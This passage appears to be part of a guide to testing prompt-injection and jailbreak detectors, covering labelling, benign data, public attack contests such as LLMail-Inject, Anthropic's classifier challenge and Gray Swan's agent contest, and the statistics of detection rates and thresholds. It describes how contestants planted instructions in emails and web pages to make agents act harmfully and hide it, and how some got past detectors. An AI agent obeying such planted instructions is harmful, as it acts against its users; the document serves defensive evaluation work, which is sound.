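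For prompts, the result of such a check depends on the target model and on chance. The same jailbreak may work on one model and fail on another, or work in three attempts out of ten. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) describes a set of 11,000 attacks written to extract an application's instructions, from which the researchers had removed any that did not work reliably on their target. This filtering gives clean labels but favours attacks suited to that target. Trying each attack several times on two or three models reduces the bias.

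Validation takes time, and some attacks expire within a day. As a compromise, AMTSO allows testers to run the detector on every sample immediately, validate the samples later, and count only the valid ones.

### Agreement between labellers

At least two people should label each input independently, without seeing the detector's verdict. The share of inputs on which they agree can be misleading if most inputs are attacks. Suppose two labellers each call 80% of the inputs attacks and agree on 90% of them. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

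κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low κ usually means that the definition needs revising, so it is best to try the definition on older attacks before the freeze date. A third person can settle the remaining disputes, and the tester can calculate the detection rate with and without the disputed cases.

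### Labels that settle late

Researchers often label malware with VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through more than 70 antivirus engines. The engines' verdicts on a new file can keep changing for months. Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 files first submitted on 31 August 2018 and had VirusTotal rescan them daily for over a year. When an engine changed its verdict, it changed back the next day more than half the time. After 50 days, only 9% of the files had verdicts that all 65 engines would keep for the rest of the study.

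Waiting therefore doesn't guarantee a stable verdict from each engine. Labels are steadier if a file counts as malicious when a minimum number of engines flag it. Zhu and colleagues found that any minimum from two to 15 worked well unless the benign files were disguised. But *Maat* (2020) reports that the accuracy of such rules changed within four months, especially for recent Android apps. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) attributes part of the problem to VirusTotal adding and removing engines, which affects new malware most.

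Labelling too early can inflate the detection rate. Malware that most engines miss at first is probably also hard for the detector under test. If the tester labels it benign, the detector's misses go uncounted and any correct detections count as false alarms. In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, 104 of 115 papers used a single set of VirusTotal results. It is better to fix the labelling rule and two scan dates in advance, perhaps one month and three months after collection, and to report how many labels changed. The tester has to request the second scan, since VirusTotal does not automatically rescan old files.

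Even late antivirus verdicts need some independent checks. AMTSO warns that antivirus products sometimes copy one another's mistakes, and that using certain products to choose test samples favours those products. Uploading a file can also reveal it to vendors, so the tester should run the frozen detector before uploading anything.

### Matching the benign inputs

Benign and malicious prompts and images must come from the same period, as Pendlebury and colleagues require for apps. If they don't, a detector can score well by recognising new product names or the look of a new camera. The benign examples also have to be recent for the false-alarm rate to reflect current use.

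The setting that prompts come from matters as much as their date. Piet and colleagues discarded the benign prompts in their forum data because most came from role-play and world-building communities, and replaced them with chatbot requests from the same months. By contrast, the benign prompts in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) come mainly from four older public collections of instructions, and a language model rewrote all of them. Such prompts are easy to obtain but are a poor guide to false alarms on today's traffic. A detector may also learn to recognise the rewriting model's style if the attacks in the test set haven't been rewritten in the same way.

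As a simple check, the tester can train a small classifier to tell the attacks from the benign inputs using only superficial features such as length, language and punctuation. If it succeeds, the two groups may be poorly matched. Some differences are real features of attacks, such as the length of many jailbreaks, so the tester shouldn't remove them all.

AMTSO's advice on difficult benign cases has changed with the type of product. In its older guidance, it tells testers to avoid rare, questionable programs that are likely to cause disputes, while in its 2026 draft it asks for legitimate tasks that resemble attacks, such as an authorised bulk export of data. Testers can use a random sample of ordinary use to estimate how many false alarms an operator can expect, and hard cases to find out what triggers them. If they mixed the two, the false alarm rate would depend on how many hard cases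 they happened to include.

Someone also has to check the benign inputs for attacks. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among their roughly 19,700 supposedly benign prompts. If they had left these in, a perfect detector would have appeared to have a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, almost three times the 0.1% at which they compared detectors.

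## Using attacks submitted by outsiders

Developers who write attacks to test their own detector tend to test what they have already thought of. For example, a developer who adds a rule against instructions hidden in web pages will test it on such instructions. Neither the detector nor the test will cover a trick that never occurred to the developer, so the score will not reflect this gap.

A small team can also write many tests from only a few ideas. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMail-Inject* that BIPIA, a public benchmark of about 35,000 prompt-injection tests, is based on 50 attack templates, and that WASP, with 84 tests, is based on two. They collected their own attacks through a public contest. Fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier benchmarks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist injections, but 32% of those from the contest did.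 Contestants were writing against working defences, so their attacks were probably harder to stop as well as more varied.

Outsiders who have read the same papers as a detector's builders may share some of their blind spots. The team that came second in the contest told the organisers that its experience of building prompt-injection detectors had helped.

### With and without access to the detector

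Some outsiders write attacks without querying the detector. The tester runs the frozen detector once on each of these attacks, and the detection rate estimates how well the detector would do on new attacks from similar people. The tester can calculate the error in this estimate with the formulas for a fixed detector and fresh attacks, adjusted for similarity among the attacks.

If participants can query the detector, they will revise the attacks it flags and try again. This adaptive testing is a search for failures. Each revised attack depends on the detector's earlier outputs, so the share flagged reflects the participants' skill and patience as well as the detector's quality. One undetected attack proves that a weakness exists. The useful measurements are how many participants find one and how much work it takes them.

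If a detector catches 99% of fresh attacks, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer. An operator worried about jailbreaks that circulate on forums needs a test on fresh attacks, and one who expects a determined attacker needs a test in which attackers adapt to the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive testing overturned the good results that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had achieved on static test sets.

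Contestants in a non-adaptive test still need a way to check whether their attacks work, so the tester can let them query the unprotected language model but not the detector. Attacks from an adaptive contest are also non-adaptive for any detector that wasn't used in it, though contestants wrote them to beat something similar.

### Three recent programmes

LLMail-Inject tested detectors and other defences around a simulated email assistant. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public attempt to break the classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI.

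| | LLMail-Inject | Anthropic's public test | Gray Swan's contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two phases, about eight and five weeks | One week | Three weeks |
| Participants | 839 | 339 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | Over 300,000 | 271,588 |
| Prize money | $16,000 offered | $55,000 paid | $40,000 offered |
| Target | Language models with known defences | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with frozen classifiers | 13 models without separate detectors |
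| Outcome | Under 1% of first-phase attempts succeeded | Four entrants passed all eight levels | 8,648 successful attacks |

### A high detection rate and a beatable detector

In LLMail-Inject, participants wrote emails to try to make an assistant send a message its user had not requested. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 40 levels, each combining one of four inbox scenarios, one of two language models and one of five defences. Three of the defences were detectors: a text classifier that Microsoft sells, a classifier called TaskTracker that reads a language model's internal activity, and a language model prompted to act as a judge. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned after each attempt whether it had flagged the email.

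The organisers later reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant call its email tool. The next table compares this replay with the contest results. The share of teams is for the scenario in which the email had to steal a figure from another message, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The last column averages over all four scenarios and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

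| Detector | Attacks caught on replay | Teams that got past it, of those that tried | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.4% | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76.1% | 44.0% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 31.8% | 506 |

The judge caught 99.4% of the replayed attacks, but almost a third of the teams that tried to get past it succeeded. The figures differ because most of the replayed emails came from levels with other defenses or from teams still working toward a solution. The two measures rank the detectors in the same order here, but a reader who saw only the 99.4% could easily conclude that the judge was unbeatable.

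For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and attracted 218 new participants. No one got past the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed too much at once to tell which improvement was responsible.

The second-phase attacks also show that when people adapt attacks to a contest's defences, the resulting test set can be harder for one detector and easier for another. The first-phase text classifier caught only 42.5% of these attacks, down from 60.4%, so Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the attacks had become harder. But the first-phase TaskTracker caught 89.6%, up from 76.1%.

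### A week against frozen classifiers

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype through a bounty programme. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

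In automated tests of an updated version, 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant.

Anthropic then ran its public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. It left the classifiers unchanged, so every attack that week targeted the same detector. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

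The five quiet days are weak evidence of strength, because Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day. All 339 counted participants passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out people who tried and failed there. Four out of 339 is unlikely to be the success rate among everyone who took part.

While the test was still running, software developer Simon Willison used his blog to criticise the goal of finding a universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The results support him, since every counted participant got at least one answer past the classifiers. Aiming for a universal jailbreak makes sense if the main fear is someone who needs help with many steps of a dangerous project, but counting only universal jailbreaks leaves out most of the attacks that the classifiers miss.

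Anthropic has continued to use outside testers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), the UK and US institutes, the research organisation FAR.AI, and human testers recruited with the help of the bounty company HackerOne attacked versions of the successor system.

### Attacks written without a detector in the way

In Gray Swan's contest, participants tried to plant instructions in emails, code or web pages that an AI agent would read while doing a task. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

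These figures don't measure detectors, because the organisers asked vendors to switch off any separate filters. This also makes the attacks useful for testing a detector. Participants adapted their attacks to the language models without seeing any detector's output, so the attacks are non-adaptive for any detector frozen before the contest.

The choice of target still affects how hard the attacks are. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. The set leans towards attacks that beat weak models, since 344 had beaten the weakest model and only 44 had beaten Opus. A tester could group the attacks by the model they first defeated and report a detection rate for each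 group.

The contest is now held repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports a new $300,000 challenge in October.

### What the prizes reward

Paying for every successful attack brings in many submissions, but it also encourages people to submit many versions of one idea. Offering a prize for each distinct technique produces more variety, but someone has to decide what counts as distinct, and participants will dispute those decisions. Deciding is easier if the organisers publish examples in advance and have two judges group the entries without seeing who sent them.

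LLMail-Inject rewarded speed and difficulty. A team's points for a level were:

max(0.75, 0.95^order) × 0.85^solves

Here *order* is 0 for the first team to solve the level, 1 for the second and so on, and *solves* is the number of teams that have solved it so far. Every new solution lowered the value of the level for everyone. At one point in the second phase, 23 teams had solved one level and three had solved another. Excluding the speed bonus, the level with three solves was worth about 26 times as much as the other. This scoring encourages teams to attack the strongest defences, which is useful for finding failures, but the resulting mix of attacks doesn't resemble ordinary traffic.

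*The Attacker Moves Second* describes a contest that instead paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Other participants could take the prize by finding a shorter one. A rule like this favours short attacks, so a detector that does badly on long documents could look better than it is.

For a non-adaptive test, the organisers can pay a fixed sum for each new attack that works on the unprotected model. They can add a bonus for attacks that the frozen detector misses, but should announce it only after entries close. If they pay bonuses while entries are still open, participants can learn about the detector from each payment.

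### Limits on queries

The query limit determines how strong an attacker the test simulates. LLMail-Inject let teams make many submissions and did not penalise failed ones. With a limit of 100 submissions, some of the teams that beat the language-model judge would have run out before succeeding, and the judge would have looked stronger. An earlier contest, described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), gave every team $20 in credits to query the models.

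Organisers who log every attempt don't need to settle on one limit for the number of attempts. They can report the share of teams that succeeded within 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and operators can use the figure closest to their own situation. An operator who suspends accounts after a few flagged messages would use the 10-attempt figure.

### Judging success

In LLMail-Inject, an attack succeeded if the assistant sent the right message to the right address, which a program could check. Gray Swan used similar checks for the harmful action, and in most scenarios also had a language model score the agent's reply from 0 to 10 for concealment and other criteria. The organisers chose the pass mark of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

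Judging whether an answer is harmful is difficult. The technical paper on Anthropic's system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a grading method that requires an answer to cover a minimum number of topics from a prepared list. In the public test, an automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. With only four winners, even one wrong verdict could matter, so Anthropic regraded the entries of the two people who had stopped one level short.

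The judge in a detector test should record separately whether each attack works and whether the detector flags it. Otherwise a participant can "beat" the detector with a harmless message. Many LLMail-Inject participants sent messages just to see how the defences would react. A language model labelled 9,452 of the first-phase prompts as not injections and 23,911 as unclear. Counting these as missed attacks would make the detectors look worse than they are.

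The opposite choice, counting only attacks that worked, can make a detector look better. About 19% of the emails that a first-phase detector flagged had triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of those it didn't flag. Changing an attack to avoid detection seems to weaken it, although a fifth of the levels had no detector, which makes the comparison less clear. The tester should state in the analysis plan which attacks count, and can report both rates.

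Chance affects the verdicts too. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model. Because there were so many attempts, they judged it impractical to run each one several times.

### Keeping a few people from deciding the score

Fifty of the 464 people in Gray Swan's contest accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. The largest contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A detector that recognised this one person's template would get credit for all 63.

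Removing exact duplicates, as Gray Swan did, doesn't solve this, so the tester also needs to check for near copies, as described earlier. In LLMail-Inject, removing repeated prompts reduced 461,640 submissions to 208,095. The challenge's second phase also blocked paraphrases of successful first-phase attacks as they came in, which pushed participants towards new ideas.

The detection rate depends on whether each attack or each participant counts equally. Suppose one participant submits 900 attacks, of which the detector catches 95%, and nine others submit ten each, of which it catches half. The detection rate is 91% if each attack counts equally and 54.5% if each participant does. The second figure is a better guide to how the detector would do against a new participant, but it gives someone who submitted only ten attacks, and may have been careless, as much weight as an expert who submitted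 900.

A compromise is to cap the number of attacks that count from any one person or technique. Dziemian and colleagues included at most nine successful attacks in their replay set for each combination of model and scenario, though a cap per person would have dealt more directly with prolific participants. Organisers of an adaptive contest can instead count teams, as in the LLMail-Inject table, where each team counts at most once per level. The analysis plan should state which rule is used.

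### How contests differ from real attacks

Contest goals are usually narrow. In most LLMail-Inject levels, attackers had to make the assistant send the word "confirmation" to one fixed address. The organisers chose this goal to collect enough attacks on each defence, but a detector trained on the data could learn to look for the address. Real attackers want money, passwords or access, and may hide their requests among kinds of business that the contest never simulated. Setting several unrelated goals would help, but organisers would collect fewer attacks for each.

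Contestants also work under different conditions from real attackers. In Gray Swan's contest, they could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. With Anthropic's grader, people learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Both conditions make attacks easier than they are in practice. But contestants have only a few weeks, and their prizes may be small compared with what a criminal could steal.

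Human contestants also don't set an upper limit on what attackers can do. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of Gray Swan's contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rate as 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

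Some participants will copy public attacks because that is the quickest way to a prize. LLMail-Inject's rules required original work, but organisers can't easily check where an idea came from. Contest entries therefore need the same date checks as attacks from any other source. Participants may also share solutions during the contest, so two teams that submit the same attack may not have found it independently.

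The organisers may have an interest in the result. Anthropic set the goal and judged the winners in a test of its own product. Microsoft helped run a contest that included its own text classifier. The classifier came last among the detectors, so there is little sign of favouritism. An outside judge or a published log of verdicts would make a good result easier to trust.

Contests also rarely supply benign inputs, and without them a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score. To avoid this, the 2024 SaTML contest also tested each defence on unrelated prompts to check that the model was still useful. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their defences on 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The text classifier flagged none of them, the language-model judge flagged 5%, and all the defences together flagged 10%. The combined defences, which no one beat in the second phase, may therefore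 raise too many false alarms for an ordinary inbox. The Enron emails are more than 20 years older than the attacks, so the false-alarm rate on current email could be quite different.

Harmless messages that contestants send to probe a detector can't replace ordinary messages, which the tester has to collect separately. A contest could also pay for harmless messages that the detector wrongly flags, which would provide hard benign cases.

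## Reading the result: sample size, uncertainty and the cause of a drop

Suppose a frozen detector catches 970 of 1,000 attacks in a public corpus and 164 of 200 in a post-freeze set. (All figures for this detector in this section are invented.) Its detection rate has fallen 15 percentage points, from 97% to 82%. Before looking for a cause, the tester needs to know how much of that drop could be due to chance.

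### The margin around the gap

With the measured rates standing in for the unknown true ones, the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 0.54 points for the corpus and 2.72 points for the post-freeze set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for tests of language models, combines two such errors like this:

SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(0.54² + 2.72²) = 2.77 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 15 ± 5.4 points, or 9.6 to 20.4. Luck in the choice of attacks is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole drop. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller set, so adding thousands of attacks to the larger corpus would narrow the interval by only about 0.1 points on each side.

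The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the developers picked this detector partly because it did well on the corpus, the 97% is too high, and the interval doesn't correct for that. The interval also can't identify the cause of a drop. For example, chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop, but the style of the new prompts might.

Comparing two detectors on the same attacks requires a smaller sample, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose a second detector catches 172 of the 200 post-freeze attacks, 4 points more than the first. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives an interval for the lead of −3.2 to 11.2 points. But if the second detector catches 12 attacks that the first misses and misses four that the first catches, Miller's formula for paired results narrows the interval to between 0.1 and 7.9 points.

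### Attacks from the same family

So far the calculation has treated the 200 attacks as independent. Suppose instead that they come from 40 families of five, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. (At 0, the result on one attack reveals nothing about its relatives. At 1, the detector catches or misses each family whole.) For families of equal size m and correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

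Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

Effective sample = 200/3 ≈ 67

The standard error of the post-freeze score rises by a factor of √3, to 4.7 points, and the interval for the gap widens to 5.7–24.3 points. The detector has still almost certainly got worse, but the loss could be modest or severe.

Real families differ in size, and nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller gives a formula that uses the actual results instead:

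SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s is 1 for a caught attack and 0 for a missed one, s̄ is the detection rate, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different attacks from the same family. A pair adds to the error if the detector caught both attacks or missed both, and reduces it if the detector caught only one. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired errors from tables of individual results.

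A detector's results on prompts from the same attack family can be very highly correlated. *Beyond AUROC* tests detectors that read a language model's internal activity, including one called MTK. On Llama 3, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, MTK caught 95.6% of 500 prompts from AutoDAN, the automated attack described earlier. It caught 0.2% of 500 prompts from SAA, an attack family that adds a string of characters to a harmful request. A tester who pooled the two families could get almost any score between those two rates by changing the mix.

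The detection rate averaged 74% across the twelve families in that test. If the families were a random sample of the techniques in circulation, the margin of error on that average would be about 18 points either way, even though the test used 3,730 prompts. The paper's own intervals come from bootstrapping, or recalculating the score on many random resamples of the data. The paper warns that these intervals reflect uncertainty within the families tested and don't show how well a detector would handle new ones.

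### Separating exposure from drift

The 15-point gap could have at least two causes. Exposure to the corpus, through contamination or benchmark overfitting, would inflate the 97%, and drift would lower the 82%. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into an "adaptivity gap" from use of the old test set, a "distribution gap" between the old and new sources, and sampling error. Two test scores from a single model aren't enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap.

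A third test set can separate the effect of exposure to the published corpus from drift. Suppose the corpus's organisers withheld 200 attacks from the same source and period, and the frozen detector catches 184 of them, or 92%. These attacks are as old as the published ones, so the fall from 97% on the published attacks to 92% on the withheld ones estimates the effect of exposure. The detector's builders had access to neither the withheld attacks nor the post-freeze ones, so the further fall to 82% on the post-freeze attacks estimates drift.

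| Part of the drop | Estimate | 95% interval if attacks are independent | 95% interval with a design effect of 3 in both sets of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, 97% → 92% | 5 points | 1.1 to 8.9 | −1.6 to 11.6 |
| Drift, 92% → 82% | 10 points | 3.5 to 16.5 | −1.3 to 21.3 |
| Total, 97% → 82% | 15 points | 9.6 to 20.4 | 5.7 to 24.3 |

Once the tester allows for families, the total drop on the new attacks is still clear, but the intervals for exposure and drift both include zero, so the data don't establish that either one contributed. The two estimates also depend on the same 200 hidden attacks. If those happened to be easy, the exposure estimate is too low and the drift estimate is too high by the same amount. With 400 attacks from 80 families in each of the two smaller sets, and the same detection rates, the intervals would run from 0.3 to 9.7 points for exposure and from 2.0 to 18.0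 points for drift.

Telling contamination and overfitting apart would take a record of what the developers trained on and which versions they tried.

### When the third set misleads

The method assumes that the hidden attacks are as hard as the published ones. The safest way to ensure this is to draw both at random from one collection before publishing anything. Recht and colleagues would have liked to use such a split but knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A hidden split would have avoided the selection bias that Engstrom and colleagues found in the recreated ImageNet set.

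The organisers should assign whole attack families to the hidden set. If a family is split between the hidden and published sets, the exposure estimate will leave out the advantage gained from the published templates. The loss of that advantage on new templates will then be counted as drift.

Even a benchmark's own training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style, which looks like a sign of exposure. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied several contamination tests to OLMo 2, a language model that had trained on the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks but not on their test questions. None of the methods reliably identified which questions the model had seen, partly because of such differences.

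A tester can check whether the hidden attacks are simply harder by running a detector that predates the corpus, much as the GSM1k team used language models older than GSM8k. If the old detector also scores 5 points lower on the hidden attacks, their difficulty probably explains the drop.

Rewriting the attacks can also distort the comparison. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on mathematics and physics papers from before and after the models' training cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts of mathematics papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower for the later papers, which suggests that they remembered the earlier ones. But when a language model turned theorems from such papers into new problems, eight models averaged 2.2 points higher on the later papers. Having a language model rephrase every attack may remove the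 evidence of exposure along with the original wording, and rephrasing only one of the three sets may create a drop unrelated to dates.

A change in the format of the attacks can also cause a drop. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA benchmark in the training data of a detector called PIGuard. At a 1% false-alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads the output of tools such as calendars and bank records. A hidden set in BIPIA's format might not reveal this weakness, because PIGuard was trained on that format. If the post-freeze attacks then arrived in tool outputs, the tester would mistake the change of format for drift.

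PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another benchmark, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks using instructions it had seen and 55.8% of the others. Exposure to an attack's wording evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score in a different setting. But only nine of the instructions were unseen, and each was used several times. If PIGuard caught either every copy of an instruction or none, the margin of error on the difference would be about 35 points, so exposure could still have a sizeable benefit.

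### How many benign inputs a test needs

False alarms are rare events, and measuring a rare event takes a large sample. Suppose the frozen detector flags none of 3,000 benign inputs. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is no help, but the earlier reasoning about perfect scores applies to false alarms too. The highest false-alarm rate q that leaves at least a 5% chance of no alarms in n independent inputs follows from:

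(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n = 3/3,000 = 0.1%

For an operator with a million benign inputs a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms a day. The test cannot distinguish this from ten a day or none. Estimating a true rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value takes roughly 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 benign inputs.

Published tests are usually much smaller. Liu obtained 339 benign tool outputs by running AgentDojo's correct tool calls with no attack present. Two of his fifteen detectors flagged none of them, so their false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 0.9%. At that rate, an agent that reads several outputs per task could have about 3% of its tasks interrupted.

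The type of benign input can matter more than the number. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of the web pages in Liu's test and 1.2% of the emails, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that contained only the words "Password updated." Testing more web pages would not have revealed either problem.

A small benign sample also makes the threshold unreliable. *Confidently Wrong* sets thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate using 399 benign prompts, so the four highest-scoring prompts determine each threshold. The threshold can also vary between training runs. *PIDS-Bench* trained one detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold with the best validation score ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

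### Keeping the threshold or resetting it

The developers of the invented detector chose a threshold for 1% false alarms before the freeze. In this example, the detector now flags 90 of 3,000 later benign inputs, or 3%. The 82% detection rate therefore makes the detector look better than it is, because it has become more likely to flag any input. The tester can use half of the later benign inputs to find a threshold that flags 1% of them, then apply it to the other half and to the attacks. If this catches 150 of the 200 attacks, the detection rate at the new threshold is 75%.

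Both results are correct. An operator who installed the detector on the freeze date and left its threshold alone would have caught 82% of attacks, with three times the expected false alarms. The result with the reset threshold measures how well the same scores could separate attacks from benign inputs for an operator who recalibrates on recent traffic. A tester who wants to split the drop into exposure and drift should use the same threshold for all three attack sets.

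Evaluators should measure the false-alarm rate on inputs that were not used to set the threshold. Liu set his 1% thresholds on the same benign inputs he reported on, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

*Beyond AUROC* reports a case in which the threshold failed to carry over. It set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 instructions from Dolly, a curated public collection. On users' real chatbot prompts, MTK's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on 200 of these prompts instead gave fewer false alarms, so the small sample was not the main problem. Using a larger set of real prompts brought the rate down to 3.2–5.4%. MTK's average detection rate with Llama 2 also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of the original detection rate had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

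In other cases, no threshold works. *Confidently Wrong* set thresholds on ordinary prompts and kept them fixed while testing three detectors on 150 documents that ended with an instruction, such as to answer in code or another language. This test changed the kind of input rather than its date, but later attacks could cause the same problems.

| Detector | Missed at the frozen threshold | False alarms at the frozen threshold | Missed after a reset to 1% false alarms | AUC |
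|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69% | 40% | 99% | 0.42 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69% | 15% | 96% | 0.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 97% | 3% | 100% | 0.59 |

At its frozen threshold, ProtectAI's detector caught 31% of the attacks and flagged 40% of the harmless documents, so a flagged document was less likely to be an attack than an unflagged one. Resetting the threshold removes the false alarms but also nearly all the detections. To fix this, the developers would have to retrain the detector or use a different design.

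A language model prompted to act as a judge missed 80.5% of the same attacks, but it had only 0.1% false alarms and an AUC of 0.91. *Confidently Wrong* concludes that the judge can still tell attacks from benign documents and that only its threshold is wrong. This may overrate the judge, because in *Beyond AUROC*, MTK had an AUC of 0.92 on the SAA attacks with Llama 3 and still caught almost none of them at about 3% false alarms. A lower threshold would help the judge somewhat, but knowing how much requires measuring its detection rate at that threshold.

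Small changes in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. With Llama 2, MTK's detection rate on SAA rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Testers should therefore report results at several false-alarm rates.

Some 2026 evaluations use both kinds of threshold. *Gate AI* applies a single threshold to all 16 of its public datasets and criticises the common practice of tuning one for each. When it compares its detector with a competitor's, it resets the threshold to match the competitor's published false-alarm rate. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, kept three outside test sets out of every stage of development, including the choice of threshold. The best detector differed between sets. *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers planted in language models, found that its signal still worked when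 the type of prompt changed, but its threshold did not. It recommends setting the threshold on traffic typical of where the detector will run.

### A summary number that hides misses

Detectors often present their scores as probabilities, and developers may report a calibration error to show that these probabilities are accurate. Calibration error is the average difference between the scores and the true share of attacks among inputs with similar scores. On documents containing scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low calibration error of 0.06 overall, but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

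*Confidently Wrong* explains that benign inputs dominate the average calibration error. This test had 778 benign inputs and only 60 attacks, so a program that scored every input zero would have a calibration error of 60/838, or 0.07. Prompt Guard 2's error of 0.06 is barely better.

The missed attacks also had scores close to zero, partly because any attack missed at a threshold of 0.004 must score below 0.004. If an operator sends uncertain cases to a human analyst, the analyst would never receive these attacks, because they would not look uncertain.

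### What to report

Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters alongside the number of questions and the standard error. *Beyond AUROC* recommends reporting false-alarm rates on realistic traffic and detection rates for each attack family. It also recommends repeating the test with different reference prompts, which are the examples some detectors compare each input with. The random seed supplied with MTK, which selects those prompts among other things, ranked first or second of about 50 seeds by average AUC on each of the four language models. A single run with that seed would therefore have made MTK look better than it typically is. The paper draws no conclusion about why the supplied seed ranked so high.

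For the invented detector, a report could state the following:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-freeze attacks | 164 of 200 caught (82%), from 40 families |
| 95% interval | 73% to 91%, allowing for families |
| Frozen threshold | 90 false alarms in 3,000 later benign inputs (3%) |
| Reset threshold | 150 of 200 caught (75%), with the threshold set for 1% false alarms on separate benign inputs |
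| Drop from the public corpus | 15 points (5.7 to 24.3) at the frozen threshold |
| Estimated effect of exposure | 5 points (−1.6 to 11.6), if the hidden attacks are as hard as the published ones |
| Estimated effect of drift | 10 points (−1.3 to 21.3), if source, format and labelling stayed the same |
| Supporting data | Results for each family and source, the origin of the benign inputs, and the number of runs |

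## Keeping the test set unseen

A leak of the test set can affect scores when the tester reuses the same attacks on a new version of the detector or on a competitor's product, or when the detector runs on the vendor's servers and can change during the test. It can't change the score of a detector that its developers froze before the leak.

### How attacks get out

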